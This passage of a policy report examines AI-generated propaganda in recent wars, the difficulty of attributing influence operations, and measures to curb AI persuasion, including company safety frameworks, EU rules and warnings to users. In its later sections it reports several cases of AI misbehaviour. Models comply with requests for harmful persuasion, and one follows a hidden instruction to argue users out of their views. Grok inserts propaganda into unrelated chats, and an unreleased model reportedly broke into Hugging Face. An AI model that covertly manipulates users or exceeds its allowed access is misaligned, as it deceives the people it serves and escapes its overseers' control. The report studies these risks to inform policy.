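AI-generated content was more prominent in the war between Israel and Iran a month later. EDMO's *The First AI War* reports that Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, considers it the first major conflict in which generative AI was central to shaping public perception. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) traces one clip of an apparent nuclear explosion, shared on TikTok as real footage from Iran, to a YouTube channel that specialises in synthetic explosions. An account linked to Iran's government reposted a fabricated video of Iranian air defences bringing down an Israeli jet.

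The volume of AI-generated content grew again after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026. Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) contrasts this surge with the early Israel-Hamas war, when false posts relied more on recycled or wrongly captioned footage. Fabricated images that made Iran look more menacing than it was had over 21.9 million views on X, according to NewsGuard figures in Al-Monitor (2026).

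Reaching such audiences took few accounts. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) describes two networks on X, each with about 20 accounts, whose posts got more than 1.1 billion views in the first month of the war. One network's posts about the supposed death of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, got 43 million views. X's recommendation system showed the posts to people, so the networks didn't need to build an audience slowly. But some of the activity may have been automated, and a billion views could come from a much smaller number of people scrolling past many posts.

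The networks probably didn't change many minds. ISD concluded that they aimed to amuse people more than to convince them. It found no firm evidence that a state was behind either one and couldn't tell whether the motive was money or ideology.

These wars also show that people can dismiss real evidence as AI-generated. On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of the children's graves, regime opponents abroad called it AI-generated, but investigators confirmed that it was real. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how every side in a war can now dismiss evidence this way.

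Distrust had also put lives at risk in June 2025. Alimardani and Rigot write that some Iranians assumed their government was inventing the death toll until they saw the damage. Israel's evacuation warnings were often vague or arrived in the middle of the night, and fake AI-generated emergency alerts circulated alongside them, so people had to guess which warnings were real. This is the clearest evidence from the three conflicts that AI-generated content complicated an important decision, but it was a decision by civilians about whether to flee.

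None of this research shows that a government attacked, escalated or stopped fighting because of synthetic content. Governments rarely publish their deliberations, so such a case could remain hidden for years. But the known reasons for these wars, such as the Pahalgam attack and the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, came before fake videos spread widely. There is better evidence for the reverse, that war increases propaganda. The Iranian operation that invented seven journalists published more often after the 2026 war began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

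### Persuading the people who decide

An operator could also try to persuade the few people who decide whether to go to war, but a leader usually hears from several advisers. If five advisers each give an estimate of 0.6 and an operation moves one of them to 0.9, the average rises only to 0.66. This increase is too small to rule out a deal in the example above, unless both sides already expect to lose little from a war. A leader who relies on one trusted friend would be easier to influence.

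Stolen messages could help an operator impersonate someone the target trusts. Anthropic found that a group it links to Russian espionage used AI while taking over people's WhatsApp accounts and copying their conversations. The group turned off read receipts so that its victims wouldn't notice, and its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Anthropic does not describe the group using the messages to persuade anyone, but the same access would let someone study how an official writes and whom they trust, and then send messages in the official's name.

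Impersonation is probably more dangerous than argument during a crisis. A chatbot might need weeks to change an official's view of a rival, while a forged order or a fake report from a colleague could affect a decision within an hour. Officials can protect themselves against these forgeries by confirming urgent messages through a second channel.

### Blaming the wrong state

Identifying who ran an influence operation gets harder as more actors gain the capability. Suppose there are three capable actors, all equally likely to be responsible. Investigators find a clue, such as a distinctive piece of software, that is certain to match the culprit but also has a one in ten chance of matching each innocent actor. If they pick at random among the actors that match, they will be right about 90 per cent of the time. With 30 capable actors, an average of nearly three innocent ones will also match,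 and the investigators will be right only about 32 per cent of the time.

More evidence can make up for this. A second, independent clue of the same quality would raise the figure for 30 actors to about 87 per cent. Motive helps too, because few of the 30 would want to influence any particular election. But AI also makes some clues less useful. Anthropic reports that the sophistication of a cyber operation is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind it, because individuals now run campaigns that used to require a skilled team.

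Victims may also blame whoever they already suspect. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers, sees only an unreliable signal of who attacked, and wants to punish only the guilty one. In the model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others also attack more, because the aggressive one will probably be blamed (Kellogg Insight, *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*). Wolitzky told MIT News that North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity if the United States always retaliated first against Russia and China.

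The model concerns cyberattacks, but its logic also applies to influence operations. An actor could also imitate a country's known methods to start a quarrel between that country and another. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga and his co-authors warn that frequent retaliation risks hitting the wrong party and escalating into a catastrophic conflict. They recommend responding forcefully when the evidence is good and accepting that a country can't punish every attack.

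A mistake about propaganda alone would probably lead to sanctions or expelled diplomats, not war. The risk of war is greater when people have died. India and Pakistan disagreed about who was responsible for the Pahalgam attack, and missiles followed within about two weeks. AI had no known part in that disagreement, but in a similar case, a confession or intercepted call forged with AI could strengthen a false accusation before anyone had time to check whether the recording was real.

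### Coups and civil wars

A coup may be easier to influence than a war between states because it can depend on what a few hundred officers believe for a few hours. Many will join whichever side they expect to win. A convincing fake recording of the president resigning could therefore help a coup succeed by persuading officers that the president has already lost. The false reports of a coup in Pakistan didn't lead to a real one, but they came mainly from Indian media, which Pakistani officers had little reason to trust.

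Sudan's army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, have been fighting a civil war since April 2023. In October of that year, a TikTok account was found to have posted cloned recordings of the former president, Omar al-Bashir, criticising the country's military leaders. This was the earliest such case that Mohamed (2026) identified in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, so AI fakes are unlikely to have helped start the war. They were also still rare compared with false text and miscaptioned pictures.

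Mohamed studied reactions to a fake recording from March 2024 in which the army's commander appeared to discuss an attack on civilians. Of the 106 most-liked comments on a post that shared it, 82 per cent were distrustful and 9 per cent trusting. But few people seem to have detected the fake. Only about a tenth of the reasons distrustful commenters gave involved AI, while 37 per cent were about the person who posted the recording. Some thought the recording was real but defended what the commander said. People who liked the army rejected the accusation, much as they might have rejected a true one.

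A politician who tried to pass off a genuine recording as AI-generated did even worse. Of 105 comments on his denial, 91 per cent were distrustful and 2 per cent were trusting. Many commenters pointed to local jokes and overlapping voices, which they thought AI couldn't yet imitate. That argument has probably become weaker since 2023. The samples are small, and the most-liked comments may not represent what most Sudanese people think.

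Fakes could still make a civil war harder to end. In Sudan, members of the public made a recording in which the paramilitary leader appeared to conspire with civilian politicians before the war. It was labelled as AI-generated, but people and national television later shared it as real. Anyone who believes it will be less willing to accept a peace deal that includes those politicians. Influence operations abroad can add to the problem. Examples include the speeches about Sudan that an operator linked to Emirati officials wrote for the UN, and LKM's articles about Congo and Rwanda, though neither is known to have affected the fighting.

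### Reasons to expect less conflict

Leaders usually have better information than the public, which helps protect them from false reports. Pakistan's navy could see that Karachi's port was intact, and India's commanders knew that they hadn't captured Islamabad. Most battlefield fakes concern events that at least one government can check for itself. Claims about what a rival intends to do next are harder to check. Poor states with few satellites or spies also have fewer ways to check a false report, so their leaders would be less protected if AI persuasion spread to their conflicts.

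Public distrust also limits what a fake can do, because people who doubt every video are harder to incite, as the Sudanese comments suggest. But the same distrust makes it harder for a government to reassure people when a report of an invasion is false, or to warn them about a real air raid.

Persuasion might sometimes replace force. In the first example above, both sides are better off than they would be in a war if A's share is between 0.5 and 0.7. So a state that can get what it wants by influencing its neighbour's voters has less reason to send troops. The neighbour may still resent losing territory or independence this way, and if it discovers the operation, the quarrel could get worse.

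The same tools can support a settlement openly. In experiments, chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories, so they might also correct false beliefs about an enemy, although the experiments didn't test this. Leaders who want peace could use these tools to explain a compromise to their own citizens. In the example where both leaders feared losing office, each public would have to move by only 0.05 for both leaders to stay in office after a deal that gave A 0.6 of the territory.

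## Can the spread be limited, and would limiting it help?

Leaders can use the same tools to inflame a crisis or to explain a peace deal, so a simple ban would do harm as well as good. A narrower measure has to target the model, the data, the staff or the channels. Most proposals concern the model, although it has already spread further than the other three.

### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though the policy has changed several times. Chinese companies have still published the strongest open-weight models. Even a perfect embargo would hardly affect someone running a persuasion campaign on a downloaded model, because each conversation costs less than a cent.

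Chips matter much more for running a popular assistant than for running a covert campaign. If 50 million people each held five conversations a day, at the 0.8 cents per conversation estimated earlier, the computing would cost $2 million a day, or about $730 million a year. A state that couldn't buy enough chips would struggle to provide that computing at any price. Export controls may therefore do more to protect companies that already have users from new competitors than to prevent covert campaigns.

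### Refusals and account bans

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, but unevenly. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports how often models tried to persuade people of things that nearly everyone considers harmful. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused, although the older Gemini 2.5 Pro tried only 35 per cent of the time. All these models now have successors that may behave differently, but an operator needs only one capable model that complies.

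Most influence operations also need only ordinary political arguments, not extreme material, and models readily supply such arguments. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the two models that followed the hidden instruction to argue against users' views on basic income. A model can't easily distinguish a university's instruction of this kind from a foreign ministry's.

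Banning an account cuts an operator off from a rented model until the operator opens another. Hackers can also use someone else's account. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If an influence operator used a stolen key, a ban would apply to the victim's account.

The investigation that leads to a ban may be more useful than the ban itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company started with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered the much larger operation behind the International Burke Institute. OpenAI couldn't take down the institute's website, but anyone who looks up the institute can now find out who was behind it.

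Experience with hacking suggests that a new method may not stay exclusive for long. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out attacks mostly without human involvement. Less than a year later, the company found that every class of attacker it investigated was working in the same way, and free software now reproduces much of the method.

### Removing a skill before release

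No company can ban someone from a model they have already downloaded, so a developer of open models has to act before publishing the weights. Moonshot tried to limit its model's hacking ability this way. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, which could seriously hinder an attack that needs many steps to succeed in a row. But the model still scored far above its predecessor's 33 per cent. A model that programs well can presumably work out a good deal of hacking for itself.

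Persuasion would be much harder to remove than hacking. A developer can recognise at least some hacking material, such as code that exploits a known flaw, but persuasive writing is everywhere, including in court judgments, textbooks, product reviews and letters to the editor. A model trained without any of it would be bad at explaining why a bridge collapsed or which of two treatments works better.

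The contest with expert debaters shows how closely an AI's ability to persuade overlaps with its ability to be useful. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by about 30 per cent. Much of its persuasiveness therefore came from producing relevant information quickly, which is also what customers pay for.

A developer could try to remove only the dishonest part of a model's persuasive skill by training it not to invent facts or use manipulative tactics. This would be worthwhile, but it might not make the model much less persuasive, since manipulative tactics did not reliably change minds in Google DeepMind's experiments. Anyone who downloads the weights can also retrain the model. Dalmiere and colleagues needed only a public dataset to make a small model more persuasive, so restoring the skill may be easier than removing it.

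### What the companies' safety frameworks promise

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first, from December 2023, covered persuasion alongside hacking and weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be instantaneous or impossible to undo. Persuasion most obviously fails the last test, since its effects build slowly and then fade. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

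The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI no longer even listed persuasion as a risk to research. He had considered its inclusion one of the best features of the first version of the framework, because similar frameworks at other companies left it out. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework.

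OpenAI has since brought the subject back, at least on paper. On 28 May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four major risks and explicitly includes influence operations and election interference. It defines three levels of danger for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. One of its benchmarks for severe harm is an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A campaign could change the result of an election and still fall well short of that benchmark.

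The preference for monitoring is reasonable for ChatGPT, because OpenAI can see how people use it. Monitoring would not work for a model running on someone else's machines.

OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, but by August it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) both give two reasons, neither related to persuasion. The forthcoming Astra model might have reached OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

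The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps its threshold for manipulation but still labels it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably cause severe harm. The update added lower warning levels for weapons and for AI that escapes control or speeds up AI research, but not for manipulation. The framework recommends the same protection against model theft for manipulation as for hacking. It argues against stronger protection because the harm would come slowly and society can defend itself.

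The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement but objects that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, with a part on independent testing, but its tests of safeguards against misuse cover only hacking and weapons.

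Both companies can also relax their limits in response to what rivals release. Google counts a release as less risky if rivals already offer similarly capable models with weaker safeguards. OpenAI would consider releasing even a model in its highest risk category if a competitor had released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025), though it promises to keep its own safeguards stronger. These clauses become easier to invoke as the capability spreads. Google acknowledges the problem and says its security recommendations will be effective only if the whole field adopts them.

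### Sanctions and a code for contractors

Sanctions target a contractor's staff and money. They can shut it out of Western banks, cloud services and customers, which would seriously hurt an advertising agency in France or a software company in Istanbul. They are much weaker against a firm whose own government protects it. Moscow's Social Design Agency, for example, drew up its plans to influence chatbots despite Western sanctions. Staff can also leave a blacklisted company and found a new one, as the former NSO employees behind IntelEye did.

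The closest thing to an international agreement on such firms is the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France started in February 2024 to curb the misuse of commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice, whose supporting governments promise to control exports of these tools, set rules for their own use and hold abusers to account. A similar code for influence contractors could commit governments not to hire firms that hide who their clients are, and to limit where former intelligence staff may work.

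The precedent isn't encouraging. The number of states with commercial hacking software has kept growing, although it might have grown faster without the process. Israel, where many of the best-known suppliers are based, did not sign the founding declaration. Influence work would also be harder to define in a code than breaking into a journalist's phone, because much of what an influence contractor does is also the normal work of a public relations agency. Some of the governments whose signatures would matter most also buy influence work. The United States hired General Dynamics IT, and Israel hired Clock Tower X.

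Mandatory disclosure, which helped journalists expose the Hanover Institute, may be more practical than a ban. But in February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, so contractors who don't register now face less risk of prosecution.

### Platforms and European law

Social media companies can restrict access to an audience, which is where newcomers are weakest. If an account costs $1 and only one in ten works, as IntelEye found, each working account costs $10. If detection improved until only one in a hundred worked, the price would rise to $100. A platform could also limit how much a new or unverified account may write, since AI loses its advantage over a good human persuader when it is limited to human speed.

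These measures miss anyone who doesn't need fake accounts, such as a radio station, an invented journalist whose articles a real editor accepts, or a network of 20 accounts that the platform's recommendation system promotes to millions. They also do little about private messages sent from a stolen account.

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating the whole field. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that use deceptive or subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where significant harm is likely, which would be very hard to prove for a single vote. Article 50, in force since 2 August 2026, requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI and developers to mark what their models generate so that software can detect it.

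EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) cites an investigation that found that only some companies offer the required detection tools. Anthropic plans to mark Claude's text with a hidden pattern that only someone with a secret key can recognise. The technology writer John Gruber fears that this will make the prose worse and lead people to accuse human writers of using AI. The marks will identify only honest or careless users, because anyone who wants to avoid detection can run an open model that doesn't add them.

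Even full compliance with Article 50 might not make chatbots less persuasive, since disclosure made no difference in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Disclosure could still help people recognise a fake crowd.

Another European measure may matter more, because it restrains the owner of a popular assistant, while nearly all other measures restrain only outsiders. EU DisinfoLab reports that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a category for services with more than 45 million EU users. OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to elections and public debate, and submit to independent audits. It is less clear how far these duties cover conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web.

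An AI assistant's owner would have some difficulty hiding an attempt to slant it. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to drive users away. Their experiment supports this for brief hidden remarks on a minor issue, but it can't rule out a shift of a point or two that nobody notices.

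### Closed offices and talks with China

While Europe was adding rules, the United States was closing or cutting back the offices that tracked foreign influence. The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024, after Congress failed to renew its mandate. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and around the same time the federal cybersecurity agency put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the smaller office that had replaced the Global Engagement Center. In August the director of national intelligence announced cuts to the intelligence centre that Jessica Brandt used to run.

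Rubio said that the State Department's office had helped to censor Americans. This worry has some basis, because an office that decides which foreign claims are false will sometimes have to judge claims that Americans also make. But closing the offices also removed people who could combine secret intelligence with the platforms' own data. Most public attribution now depends on companies that can see only their own services. Google's case for modest security depends on society having working defences.

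An agreement with China could in principle limit the spread in a way no single government can. Most of the best open models come from Chinese companies, so Beijing could slow the spread by telling them to stop publishing weights. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that a September 2026 summit led to regular talks and a channel for AI incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China's account said that AI should stay under human control. The American treasury secretary added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement included this.

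The subjects these accounts describe did not include influence operations, but the incident channel could still be useful for handling them. If a forged order or fabricated recording appeared during a crisis over Taiwan, each government could ask the other about it before reacting. That would require only a quick answer that the other side has some reason to believe. A promise to refrain from influence operations would be much harder to check, and it wouldn't bind Iran, Russia or a contractor in Tel Aviv.

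### A warning before the conversation

All these measures try to restrain the persuader, but another approach is to prepare the people being persuaded. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that takes under a minute to read. They told people that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, for example by presenting only one side of an issue.

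The two experiments involved 3,208 Americans. In the first, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, they discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's view, or in a random direction if the person was near the middle of the scale. A randomly chosen group saw the warning first, and their opinions moved 48 per cent less than those of people who didn't. The uncertainty range for that estimate is 37 to 60 per cent.

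Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would take. This made no detectable difference, so a general warning may be enough. A school or newspaper could give one even though it can't know a particular chatbot's instructions. The warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI as a whole.

There are reasons to be cautious about the figure of one half. The warning reduced the shift by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the average shift without it was about 8 points, which gives a reduction of a quarter rather than a half. The results differ because the two calculations weight the topics differently and the average of 8 points is very uncertain. People who have just read about AI manipulation may also be reluctant to admit that an AI changed their mind.

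The bigger uncertainty is how long the protection lasts. Participants read the warning just before the conversation and gave their opinions just after it, whereas a lesson at school would have to work months or years later. In a covert operation, the target may not realise that the warning applies, because the AI claims to be a person. Orchinik and Rand also leave open whether people became better at spotting one-sided arguments or simply more resistant to all arguments. If they became more resistant to all arguments, the same warning could make chatbots less effective at correcting conspiracy theories or encouraging vaccination.

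A warning is nevertheless cheap, works whichever model the persuader uses, and doesn't require anyone to decide who may have access. Warnings are easiest to show inside an assistant, but the assistant's owner would have to allow them, and the owner may be the persuader.

### Fewer persuaders or more?

Any limit on access also determines who keeps it. If the best persuasive systems stayed with a few American and Chinese companies and the government agencies that can pressure them, those organisations could influence other countries in ways that nobody else could match or even study. But if everyone had these systems, many more governments, political parties and contractors could run deceptive campaigns, and victims would find it harder to identify who was responsible.

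The persuasion experiments give some support to the fear of concentrated power, because they suggest that the owner of a popular assistant could shift more votes than an outsider who has to advertise a chatbot. Restricting models would weaken the outsider without limiting the owner.

Supporters of restriction therefore need to show both that wide access is dangerous and that their measure would constrain the people likely to abuse the technology, who can already download a good model. A rule that held back only future models would delay the spread, but unless China joined in, perhaps by little more than the four to ten months by which open models trail closed ones. Anyone who proposes such a delay should be able to say what defenders would do with the time and who would watch the organisations that kept access. The companies' own promises are weak protection, because their frameworks class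 this risk as exploratory.

Supporters of openness need evidence that free models spread influence as well as software. An opposition party that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can write as fluently as a state broadcaster, but it still doesn't have a broadcaster's audience. It would also help to know whether fact-checkers, auditors and small newsrooms use open models as actively as propagandists do. Researchers clearly benefit, since Hackenburg and colleagues could train the open Llama models in ways that a company might not allow with its own. Most known operations have had small audiences, which suggests that additional abusers may do little harm, but agents have become far more capable since many of those operations began.

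A compromise would be to let nearly anyone rent strong models but not download them, so that suppliers could detect abuse. Most governments would have trouble accepting this, because a ministry in Brasília or Jakarta would have to send its requests to a foreign company that could read them and cut off its access, perhaps on orders from Washington or Beijing. The ministry would see the rule more as a way to keep the United States and China permanently ahead than as a safety measure.

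The two sides have less reason to disagree about controlling the channels. Removing fake accounts, making contractors name their clients and auditing popular assistants would restrain both newcomers and dominant owners, whoever has the best model. But a government that can inspect an assistant's political answers can also press its owner to change them, so it matters a great deal who appoints the auditors and whether they have to publish their findings.
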